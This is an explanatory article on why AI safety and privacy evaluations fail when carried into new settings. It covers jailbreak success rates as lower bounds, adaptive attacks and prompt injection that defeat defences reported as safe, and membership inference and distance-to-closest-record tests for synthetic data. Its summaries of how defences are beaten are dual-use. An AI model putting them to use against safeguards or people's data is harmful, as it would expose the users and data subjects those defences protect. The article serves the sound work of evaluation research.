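# How safety evaluations fail when carried into a setting they were not designed for

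## What a safety evaluation measures and what it assumes

A safety evaluation tests an AI system and produces a result that people use to judge whether the system is safe in some respect. Some evaluations check whether a model leaks private records. Others attack a model to see whether its defences hold, or test its knowledge of weapons and hacking. Designers create each evaluation with a particular strength of attacker, kind of data, system, and decision in mind. These conditions are the evaluation's design setting. Problems arise when people use the evaluation, or only its result, in a new setting where those conditions no longer hold, but interpret the result as before.

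Reusing a safety evaluation makes sense because a shared test lets people compare systems, and building a new one takes time and expertise. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) notes that many organisations adopting AI lack the means to evaluate it themselves and must rely on whatever tools are available, which rarely fit the questions they care about most. Before reusing a test, it therefore helps to know what it assumes, which requires examining its parts.

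### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a company has a chatbot that answers questions about household chemicals. The company wants to know whether users can get poison recipes out of it with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Its testers draw 300 harmful requests at random from a large pool and send each one to the chatbot in 20 published jailbreak phrasings. A second model checks the answers for harmful content and flags none. The company reports a jailbreak success rate of zero and opens the chatbot to the public.

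This evaluation has six parts. The system is the chatbot with its settings, such as its standing instructions and the randomness in its answers. The 300 requests are the inputs, and the 20 phrasings are the attacks. The second model is the grader, or judge. A summary statistic turns the verdicts into one number, which informs a decision, here the public launch. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe jailbreak tests in similar terms in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They stress that the requests stand in for all the harmful requests that matter, and that the judge's verdicts stand in for the expert rulings one would really want.

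A safety evaluation rests on two sets of assumptions, the threat model and the data regime. The threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what access they have and how much they can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The data regime is how the testers collected their data and how those data relate to what the system learned from or will meet in use.

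### Why a reported rate is a floor

The company's figure is an attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden result. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the requests, $A$ for the set of attacks, $S$ for the system and $J$ for the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{a\in A}\;J\big(S(a(x_i)),\,x_i\big).$$

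For each request, the testers keep the attacker's best result from any attack on the list, then average these results over the requests. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applies the same rule to image classifiers, counting a picture as broken if at least one of four attacks succeeds on it.

If the attacker has a larger set of attacks $B$ that includes all of $A$, then for each request the maximum over $B$ is at least the maximum over $A$, because every attack in $A$ is still available. The same holds for the average over requests, so $\mathrm{ASR}(A)\le\mathrm{ASR}(B)$. The measured rate is therefore only a lower bound on what a better-equipped attacker can achieve.

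In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) measured how much an evaluation can understate a model's vulnerability to attack. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had kept 75% accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation. A stronger search for attacks reduced that to zero. For another defence, which trained the classifier on attacked images, they could show only that the true accuracy was below the original 47%. Nobody can tell from the original figure alone whether the gap is large or small. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a similar point about capabilities. A model that completes a task can certainly do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find a way to get the model to do it.

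The inequality holds only under two conditions. The judge must be right, because false alarms push the rate up. The real attacker must also have at least the testers' options, but testers inside a company may have the model's full parameters or a version without safety training. Carlini and colleagues recommend erring towards giving testers too many options rather than too few. A defence that withstands an attacker with complete knowledge of it also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not true.

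### Zero failures in 300 trials

A test that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, though only for the request pool and phrasings it used. Let $p$ be the share of requests in the pool that would succeed with at least one of the 20 phrasings. If the 300 trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 0.05 when $p\approx0.0099$, just under 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials without a success would have less than a 5% chance of happening, and in that sense 1% is a 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication approximate the bound as $3/n$ for $n$ patients, when $n$ is more than 30.

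Even with a bound of 1%, a million such requests could yield 10,000 successes. The bound also assumes that the 300 requests are independent. If they were really 30 requests, each in ten near-identical wordings that succeeded or failed together, the company would have only 30 trials and a bound of about 9.5%. Most importantly, the calculation covers only requests drawn from the same pool in the same way, and attackers who have nothing better than those 20 phrasings.

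### Changing one part at a time

If the company gives its chatbot a web browser and changes nothing else, the bound does not apply to the new system, because the 300 trials sampled the behaviour of the old one. Behaviour can differ greatly between systems even when the underlying model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then put the same model inside better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

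If the requests change instead, say to questions from trained chemists, the sampling argument no longer applies, because a random sample from one pool doesn't support statistical conclusions about another. An attacker can also invalidate the argument within the original pool by choosing requests rather than drawing them at random. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that fails once in a billion times. It has less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random tests, but those odds don't apply to someone who deliberately looks for the failure.

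The company's 20 phrasings are a static attack set, a list fixed before the defence was tested. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads to turn it against its user's intent. Some defences with low attack success rates on a static benchmark let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could revise the wording against them. Passing a static test shows that a defence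 recognises the attacks on the list. This is useful and easy to check, whereas adaptive attacks take so many resources to run that the prompt injection comparison used a subset of 40 cases. But Carlini and colleagues regard passing a static test as necessary and far from sufficient.

A change of grader is harder to notice. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

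$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the company's judge catches only six in ten successful attacks and raises no false alarms, the 1% bound on the success rate the judge reports becomes a bound of about 1.7% on the true rate. This correction is modest, but the company can make it only if it knows how the judge performs on this chatbot's answers, because a judge may do well on one system's output and badly on another's.

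The choice of summary statistic can change the result even when the behaviour being measured stays the same. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method was allowed 392 answers per request to find a success, while the other was allowed one.

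Whether an evaluation result is useful depends on the decision it informs. A rate good enough for opening a chatbot to customers may be useless for deciding whether a model would help someone commit a poisoning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model can output from tests of what a person can do with the output, and notes that most safety metrics are proxies for the risk at issue. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly reported pass or fail rates. Such a rate is an observed frequency on chosen prompts. Estimating the probability of harm also requires knowing how often people send such prompts and how bad the consequences are. By their calculation, two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they imply.

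### Bad tests and misplaced tests

Social scientists have long distinguished three kinds of validity, and an inference from a test can go wrong on any of them. Internal validity is the extent to which the test identifies the true cause of its result. If a network fault had cut off every answer after ten words, the company's zero would be due to the fault and not to safety training. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Construct validity is the extent to which the test measures the property it is said to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes all three and warns that none can substitute for another. It adds that a measure with construct validity in one condition may lack it in another.

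The warning matters because people carry evaluations into new settings in two ways. They may carry the result, as when the company quotes its zero to customers of a later product, which raises the question of external validity. Or they may run the procedure again in the new setting, which produces a new number that may not mean the same thing as the old one. For example, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) found that a copyright test run in Yoruba measured capability instead, because the model could not write fluent song lyrics in that language.

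A test that fails in a new setting is not necessarily a bad test, because a bad test fails even in the setting it was designed for. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly harmless. High success rates on such prompts are poor evidence of policy violations in any setting. By contrast, the designers of an image classifier may test it after claiming only that it resists pixel changes up to a stated size. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attacker who alters the picture in some other way has not refuted that claim, because it never covered such changes. The test may be sound, and the mistake is to rely on it as evidence of safety against that attacker.

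It is not always clear whether an evaluation is being used outside the setting it was designed for. Only 34% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specify which risks they leave out, and if the designers never stated a setting, it is hard to tell whether a user has left it. The passage of time also makes this harder to judge. Nasr and colleagues observe that the jailbreak lists researchers now reuse did work against some earlier models when the lists came out. Whether such a list is now a bad test or is only out of date for newer models seems partly a matter of wording. Either way, the result supports the narrow claim that the chatbot resisted these 20 phrasings, but not the broad claim that it is safe from jailbreaks.

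### Cash machines and oximeters

Both problems are older than AI safety. In the early 1990s, customers of British banks complained of "phantom withdrawals" they had not made, and the banks replied that their systems did not make mistakes. In theory, the security was good. Banks derived each four-digit PIN from the account number with a published cipher and a secret key, so a thief with a stolen card and three guesses should have succeeded less than once in 3,000 attempts. Ross Anderson reported how the money had actually been taken in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). Staff stole cards and PINs. Some banks issued PINs with far less variety than the theory required. One bank borrowed a laptop from a contractor to set up a master key, and the laptop recorded the key.

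The equipment's designers had prepared for criminals with the skills of a government signals agency, and had assumed that the banks buying it would install and run it competently. Anderson called this threat model "completely wrong". Only two of the sophisticated technical weaknesses he described had led to losses, and he thought poor implementation could equally be blamed for those losses. He was advising customers who were suing the banks, and his paper describes types of fraud without counting them, so the exact share of losses from each type can't be worked out from it. The banks' argument against these customers lacked internal validity because it overlooked theft by local branch staff, which would also produce disputed transactions clustered near customers' homes. The banks had attributed the cluster to careless customers, on the grounds that a computer fault would scatter bad transactions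 across the country.

Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices were less reliable for Black patients. Gaikwad cites a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues that compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from the same patients within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan Hospital, when the oximeter showed a tolerable 92 to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (2022) objects that the study pooled devices from several makers, so it can't show that any particular model is biased, but notes that other researchers first reported the bias in 2005. A later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*,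 concludes that hidden low oxygen is likely more common among Black patients, but finds too little evidence to say firmly how much the disparity affects their treatment and recovery.

Gaikwad draws on both episodes to define a "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the population a threat model was written for and the population the deployed system encounters. More effort within the original threat model does not close this gap, because an automated attacker searches a fixed list of harms more thoroughly than people do but cannot detect that a harm is missing from the list. The concept fits the oximeters closely but the cash machines less well, because the cash machines' designers misjudged the thief and the bank clerk more than the customer. It does not cover cases in which the users stay the same while the system, the grader or the decision changes.

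## Dataset-wide privacy scores used to promise privacy to individuals

A model can reveal a person's medical condition without reproducing their record. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (Mendelevitch and Lesh, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on data from a study of HIV-positive patients. Even if HIV status is not among the data fields, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has HIV. Trying to determine whether a record was in the training set is called a membership inference attack. Researchers usually report how well such attacks work across a whole dataset, and developers have used those figures to reassure each person in it.

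### Guessing who was in the training data

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker guesses which it is. Later tests on web-trained models violated the game's assumption that both kinds of record come from the same source.

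The attacker computes a score from the model's behaviour on the record and guesses "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score uses the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. Training reduces the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests membership. But almost any model will have a low loss on an easy record, such as a clear photo of a frog, even if it wasn't trained on that photo. A single threshold for all records therefore cannot separate easy records from memorised ones.

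Shadow models deal with this problem. The attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without, and so learns how a model typically treats that record in each case. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, takes the confidence $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label. It rescales this as $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the values follow a bell curve fairly closely. The attacker fits one curve to the models that had the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the models that did not. Then the attacker queries the real model, obtains $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and computes

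$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the height of the fitted curve at the observed value. A large $\Lambda$ means the model behaves on the record like models trained on it.

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to the correct labels of two photos, so that $\phi$ is about 2.94 for both. For the first photo, shadow models average 3 when trained with the photo and 0 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The observed value is then about 76 times as likely if the photo was in the training set. The second photo is easy to classify, so shadow models average 3.2 with it and 3 without it. With the same standard deviations, the ratio is about 0.97, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the photo was in the training set.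 An attack that used only the loss would treat the two photos identically.

### Scores made for comparing attacks

For years, researchers showed that a new attack beat the old ones by comparing average accuracy or AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Carlini and colleagues objected that these averages don't show whether an attacker can identify any members with confidence. They compare a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

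The loss attack shows the same problem in practice. When Carlini and colleagues ran it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was right about 60% of the time overall, but that accuracy came from recognising non-members. Among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time.

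They therefore recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. This is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging, say, one non-member in a thousand. By that measure, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members, and the best earlier attack identified 2.2%. The loss attack identified none, although its average accuracy was only about four percentage points below LiRA's.

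The rate at which an attack identifies members is a good way to rank attacks, and a high rate also proves that a model leaks. Developers of privacy defences then adopted the same rate and took a low value as evidence that a defence protects the people in the data. Carlini and colleagues also had audits in mind, and wrote that an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes even a few users. But their rate is a share of all members, so exposing a few users barely changes it.

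Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, had already warned that aggregate results hide differences between individuals. They proposed supplementing the aggregate with a score for each record's probability of being in the training data. They also found that the attacks in use were weak. Two defences had reportedly limited attackers to between 50.1% and 51.6% accuracy, barely better than random guessing. Simpler attacks, which compared the model's outputs against well-chosen thresholds, reached between 58.6% and 74.2% on the same defences.

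### A defence that exposes one person completely

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, extended the criticism to the true positive rate itself, which Tramèr had helped to recommend in the LiRA paper. They describe a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which picks one person and publishes only whether that person's record is in the training data. That person has no privacy, although everyone else's is perfect.

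Now evaluate this defence in the usual way, on a dataset $D$ of which a random half are members. For any attack,

$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

The last term comes from an attacker who accuses only the named person, and only when the output is 1. With 50,000 records, there are 25,000 members. In half of all training runs, the named person is a member, and the attacker finds 1 of the 25,000. In the other half, the attacker finds nobody, so the average true positive rate is 1 in 50,000, with no false positives. Accusing other people at random raises both rates equally. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best possible true positive rate is 0.102%, compared with 0.1% for pure guessing. Adding another 50,000 records would halve this gap, but the defence would still publish the named person's membership.

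Ordinary training protects people unevenly. Aerni and colleagues examined 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the photos, and ran LiRA, a membership inference attack, on them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Across the whole dataset, the attack identified 4% of the photos used in training. When they computed this rate for each photo separately, across all the classifiers, it was 99.9% for the most exposed photo. The photos most at risk had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or unusual content, such as a boat on land.

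### Five defences tested again

Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used canaries, which are records that testers plant in the training data to stand in for the most exposed real ones. They planted 500 at a time and trained 64 models per defence, including each canary in the training data for a random half of the models. For most defences, the canaries were photos with random wrong labels. On undefended models, these were about as exposed as the most exposed real photo. Using the 500 most exposed real photos instead would have given a rate of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

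Four of the five defences came from research that presented them as protecting privacy:

- HAMP discourages overconfident predictions and then scrambles the confidence values it outputs, keeping only the order of the classes.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. A "student" model then learns each record's answer only from teachers that never had that record.
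- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains the student only on synthetic images.

The fifth, self-supervised learning, is a general technique for training a model on images without their labels and then adding a simple classifier. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions of it, SimCLR and MoCo.

The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues produced the "standard" column by running LiRA on random records themselves, rather than taking figures from the papers that proposed the defences, so all the defences are measured the same way.

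| Defence | Standard attack, random records | Adapted attack, canaries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.3% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93.1% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.2% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
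| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.9% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100% | 94.5% |

Measured leakage from the five defences rose by a factor of 7 to 55. Their ranking also changed. DFKD looked the most private of the five under the standard attack but was second worst on canaries.

The columns differ in both the attack and the records, and how much each contributes to the increase varies by row. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, both columns use LiRA, so the whole increase comes from testing different records. LiRA was unsuitable for HAMP because it relies on the confidence values that HAMP scrambles. Aerni and colleagues instead checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted or mirrored copies of a photo, which almost tripled the rate on random records before any canaries were used. For self-supervised learning, they also gave the attacker access to the internal part of the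 model that learns from unlabelled images. This assumes a stronger attacker, so those two rows are not a like-for-like comparison.

SELENA shows why the choice of canary matters. Its designers proved that the teachers leak nothing about a record when queried only on that record, but the proof does not cover records that resemble each other. If a mislabelled photo has a near-duplicate in the training set, teachers that learned the wrong label from the first photo can pass it on when queried on the second. The rate was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% for mislabelled canaries with duplicates. Aerni and colleagues found some such pairs in CIFAR-10, though SELENA's designers had thought them unlikely.

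The canary figures come from a single dataset, and Aerni and colleagues could check canaries against the most exposed real photo only on undefended models. For defended models, they chose canaries by reasoning about how each defence works. The 72.2% rate applies to an unusual record, and most people in a dataset face a much smaller risk. But a developer who promises privacy to every individual is also promising it to people with unusual records.

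### Differential privacy as a yardstick

The DP-SGD rows in the table come from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output of a computation. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

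$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

Let $D$ contain the target record, let $D'$ lack it, and let $O$ be the outputs that lead the attacker to guess "member". The left side is then the attacker's true positive rate on that record, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. So $\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$ for every record and every attack, including attacks not yet invented. With $\varepsilon=1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can exceed a true positive rate of about 0.27%. With $\varepsilon=7$ at the same false positive rate, the limit is above 100% and does not constrain the attacker. Name and shame satisfies the definition only if $\delta=1$, which provides no protection.

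DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee. At each training step it caps the influence of every record and adds random noise. A small $\varepsilon$ requires a lot of noise, which lowers accuracy. Defence papers had used this loss of accuracy to argue for their own methods, but none of the five evaluations had compared its defence with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and gave up the guarantee. Their $\varepsilon$ was above 3,000 for the medium-accuracy model and above $10^8$ for the high-accuracy one.

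Even so, DP-SGD beat the other defences at similar accuracy. Its medium version exposed 2.7% of canaries, while HAMP exposed 28.5% at the same accuracy. The advantage ended near 92% accuracy, where DP-SGD exposed 63.2% and SELENA was both more accurate and exposed fewer canaries. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no method can do well there, because a classifier may have to memorise rare examples to get similar ones right. Without a meaningful guarantee, DP-SGD's low figures are also only lower bounds on exposure. They were measured with LiRA, which no known attack beats against the final model, but a stronger attack could expose more.

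### A check for copied records

Hospitals, banks and statistical offices increasingly share synthetic data, tables of invented people that a model generates after learning the patterns in real records. Many of them check privacy with Distance to Closest Record (DCR), a much simpler measure than membership inference. DCR is the distance from a synthetic record to the most similar real one. *TabKDE* (2026), which proposes a new generator, cites a 2004 paper by Mateo-Sanz and colleagues for the measure and notes that a distance of zero means an identical match. Mendelevitch and Lesh, presenting the technology of the synthetic data company Syntegra, listed DCR under "copy protection metrics", separately from their disclosure tests, which included membership inference.

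DCR suits that purpose. If a generator merely copies its training data with small changes, the distances will be close to zero. To decide how close is too close, testers hold back some real records from training and see how near those lie to the training records, since real people resemble one another too. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, set out the usual rule. For every synthetic record, compute the distance to the nearest training record, and take the 5th percentile of these distances, the value that 5% of them fall below. Do the same for the held-back records. The synthetic dataset passes if

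$$Q_{5\%}\big[d(D_{\text{syn}},D_{\text{train}})\big]\;\ge\;Q_{5\%}\big[d(D_{\text{hold}},D_{\text{train}})\big].$$

Testers often add two related checks. One counts exact matches, and the other compares the distance to the nearest real record with the distance to the second nearest.

Roughly speaking, a dataset that passes has no more close matches than chance would produce. People came to treat this as evidence that the data are anonymous, which matters legally because the GDPR, the main data protection law in the EU and UK, does not apply to anonymous data. European regulators ask whether someone could single out a person, link records about them, or infer facts about them. According to *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), the developers of a generator called Avatar matched each of their privacy metrics, including DCR, to one of these criteria. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) report in *Rethinking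 Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that half of the leading vendors rely entirely on similarity metrics to show clients that their data are private. They also report that the European Commission used such metrics to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

The scores were first used to check whether a faulty generator was copying its training data, which involves no attacker, but anonymity by definition involves one. The UK regulator asks what a competent and motivated intruder could find out. Ganev and De Cristofaro built two small examples in which data that pass the test still expose people. In the first, the synthetic data are an exact copy of the held-back records. They pass because they are exactly as far from the training data as the held-back records are, yet publishing them exposes every person in the held-back set. In the second, three synthetic records are slightly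 altered copies of unusual training records, and another 70 sit at a single harmless point. The three copies make up about 4% of the data, so they fall below the 5th percentile and don't affect the result. Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge that these cases are contrived and compare them to the unit tests that programmers write for extreme inputs.

### Datasets that pass and still leak

Yao and colleagues tested the measure on realistic data. They combined three established generators with three datasets, from a US census, a UK census and a Portuguese bank, which gave nine setups and more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In each setup they attacked 100 real records that an earlier method had identified as probably vulnerable. For each record they trained 1,000 shadow generators, half of them on data that included the record. They then trained a classifier on the resulting synthetic datasets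 to recognize patterns that indicate the record was included, and tested this attack on another 1,000 generators.

In seven of the nine setups, every dataset passed both DCR and the stricter version that adds the two related checks. In the other two, 12% and 0.4% of datasets failed the stricter version. Yet in most setups the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the records, and for some it exceeded 0.8. Yao and colleagues computed each AUC for a single record across many generators, so safe records could not lower it as they can lower a dataset-wide AUC. In the setup with the most failures, the attack worked equally well when they left out the datasets that had failed, so passing did not indicate a lower risk to these records.

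To test whether the risk was limited to outliers, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records for one generator and one dataset. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200, even though all the synthetic datasets passed the dataset-wide privacy tests. The risk therefore extended beyond a few unusual records, but not to all of them. However, 1,000 people is a small training set, and one person's record may be harder to detect in a model trained on a million.

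The clearest leak involved a record in the US census data with an AUC of 0.94. It was the only record that gave "Holland-Netherlands" as the person's native country. Generators trained on it produced at least one synthetic person from Holland-Netherlands in 92% of cases, and generators not trained on it never did. An attacker who sees that value in the output knows that the real person was in the training data. DCR misses this because it adds up differences over all the columns, and a single country adds little to the total. The synthetic people from Holland-Netherlands were not the ones closest to the real person. A tester could add a check for unique values, but Yao and colleagues reply that leaks can also come from combinations of columns nobody thought to check, which an attack that learns from shadow models can discover.

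They also tested diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that turns random noise into data step by step. They trained ten models of each of two types, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed DCR. Yet for all ten datasets of one type and more than half of the other, an attacker with access to the model's parameters identified more than 20% of members without wrongly flagging any non-members. Each model was tested on only 200 non-members, so by the $3/n$ rule the true false positive rate could still be about 1.5%. The result is therefore strong evidence of leakage, but weaker evidence that an attacker could be nearly certain about any individual.

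Some developers use the average distance as a continuous score to compare generators. In one of the nine setups, Yao and colleagues found no relation between this score and the attack's success. For the diffusion models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. The largest correlation is in the wrong direction for DCR, since greater distance went with more leakage, but ten models are too few to conclude much.

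### The case for cheap and average measures

The best argument for DCR is that its users can compute it quickly on data they already have, without training extra models or making the data less useful. The attack by Yao and colleagues needed thousands of generators, so it covered every record in only one setup. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) calls distance measures "practical proxies" and accepts that only differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. But a proxy has to track what it stands for, and DCR did not in these experiments. A failed test is still worth acting on, because the generator is probably copying.

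Ganev and De Cristofaro favour differential privacy but list several drawbacks: the noise distorts data on small groups most, nobody agrees on a safe value of $\varepsilon$, and the software is hard to write correctly. Annamalai and colleagues audited six implementations of differentially private generators and found that four violated their privacy guarantees. Simple tests could easily have missed these failures. For one generator with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 4, an attacker with access to the model measured leakage equivalent to an $\varepsilon$ of 3.10, whereas attacks that used only the synthetic data measured 0.00. Annamalai and colleagues name the distance to the closest record as one of the common forms of these weaker attacks.

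Average measures are easier to defend than DCR. A regulator judging how serious a breach is will want to know whether an attacker can identify ten people or ten thousand, which can't be determined from the most exposed record alone. Song and Mittal therefore recommended reporting aggregate and individual risk together. Aerni and colleagues accept that a fully worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic, since it lets an adversary choose the entire dataset, but they argue that this does not justify the opposite extreme of averaging over everyone. They instead look for the worst-off people in an ordinary dataset, which seems the right level for a promise to individuals.

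Distance can also be used as an attack instead of a pass mark. In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) released differentially private synthetic data based on about 600 university students who wore rings that tracked their sleep and heart rate, and recommended $\varepsilon=5$. They also simulated an attacker who knows a student's data, finds the closest synthetic record, and guesses "member" if the distance is below a threshold learned from earlier runs. The audit by Annamalai and colleagues suggests that this attack is easy to resist, so the case for privacy rests mainly on the differential privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon=5$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the guarantee allows a true positive rate of up to about 15% for any one student. This worst-case limit is far looser than the 0.27% at $\varepsilon=1$, but it applies to each student separately.

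### DCR in 2026

Researchers still use DCR widely, but they apply the name to several different statistics. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) counts the synthetic records whose distance to a real record is below a chosen percentile of the distances between real records. In *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), DCR is the share of synthetic records closer to a training record than to a test record, corrected for the sizes of the two sets. *ReMIA* (2026) instead measures how many training records are closer to the synthetic data than to held-out data. A good DCR in one paper therefore can't be compared with a good DCR in another.

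Some developers now build the measure into the generator. *TabKDE* learns how far apart real records usually are and generates data with similar spacing. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* filters out synthetic records that fall too close to a real one. Both steps reduce copying, but they also make a good DCR result less informative, because the generator is now designed around the quantity that the test measures. A distance filter could easily have kept the synthetic people from Holland-Netherlands, since they were not especially close to the real one.

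Privacy specialists have largely turned against DCR as proof of anonymity. *Neighborhood Watch* warns that attacks can succeed even when distance metrics suggest the data are safe. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote a report published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which describes distance metrics on their own as "known to be ineffective at protecting all privacy concerns" and suggests membership inference attacks as a useful addition. They also cite a European Data Protection Board opinion that assessments of an AI model's anonymity should use state-of-the-art attacks. The academic criticism comes from a fairly small group of researchers, and Ganev is an author of three of the papers discussed here. But Yao and colleagues' central finding comes from experiments with public datasets and public generators, which others can repeat.

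*Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), published in November, still uses DCR to judge privacy. It reports DCR under the heading "No Patient Duplication", and detecting duplicates is what the metric was made for. But the paper also rescales DCR into a privacy score, where 0 means minimal privacy and 1 means that the synthetic data are as far from the real data as random data would be. It accepts every generator as "sufficiently private" because all of them scored above 0.1. The paper acknowledges that this threshold may seem arbitrary and proposes a test based on random permutations as an alternative. The main excuse for relying on distance is that full membership inference attacks require too much computation. *ReMIA* tries to remove that excuse by offering a substitute that requires less, and it keeps DCR only as a baseline.

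## Tests for training-data membership, moved from controlled experiments to web-trained models

Researchers who run membership inference attacks on image classifiers or synthetic data generators usually control the training data, so they can split one dataset at random into members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attack, using classifiers the researchers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. Later researchers applied the same kind of attack to large language models whose training data they had not chosen and often could not see.

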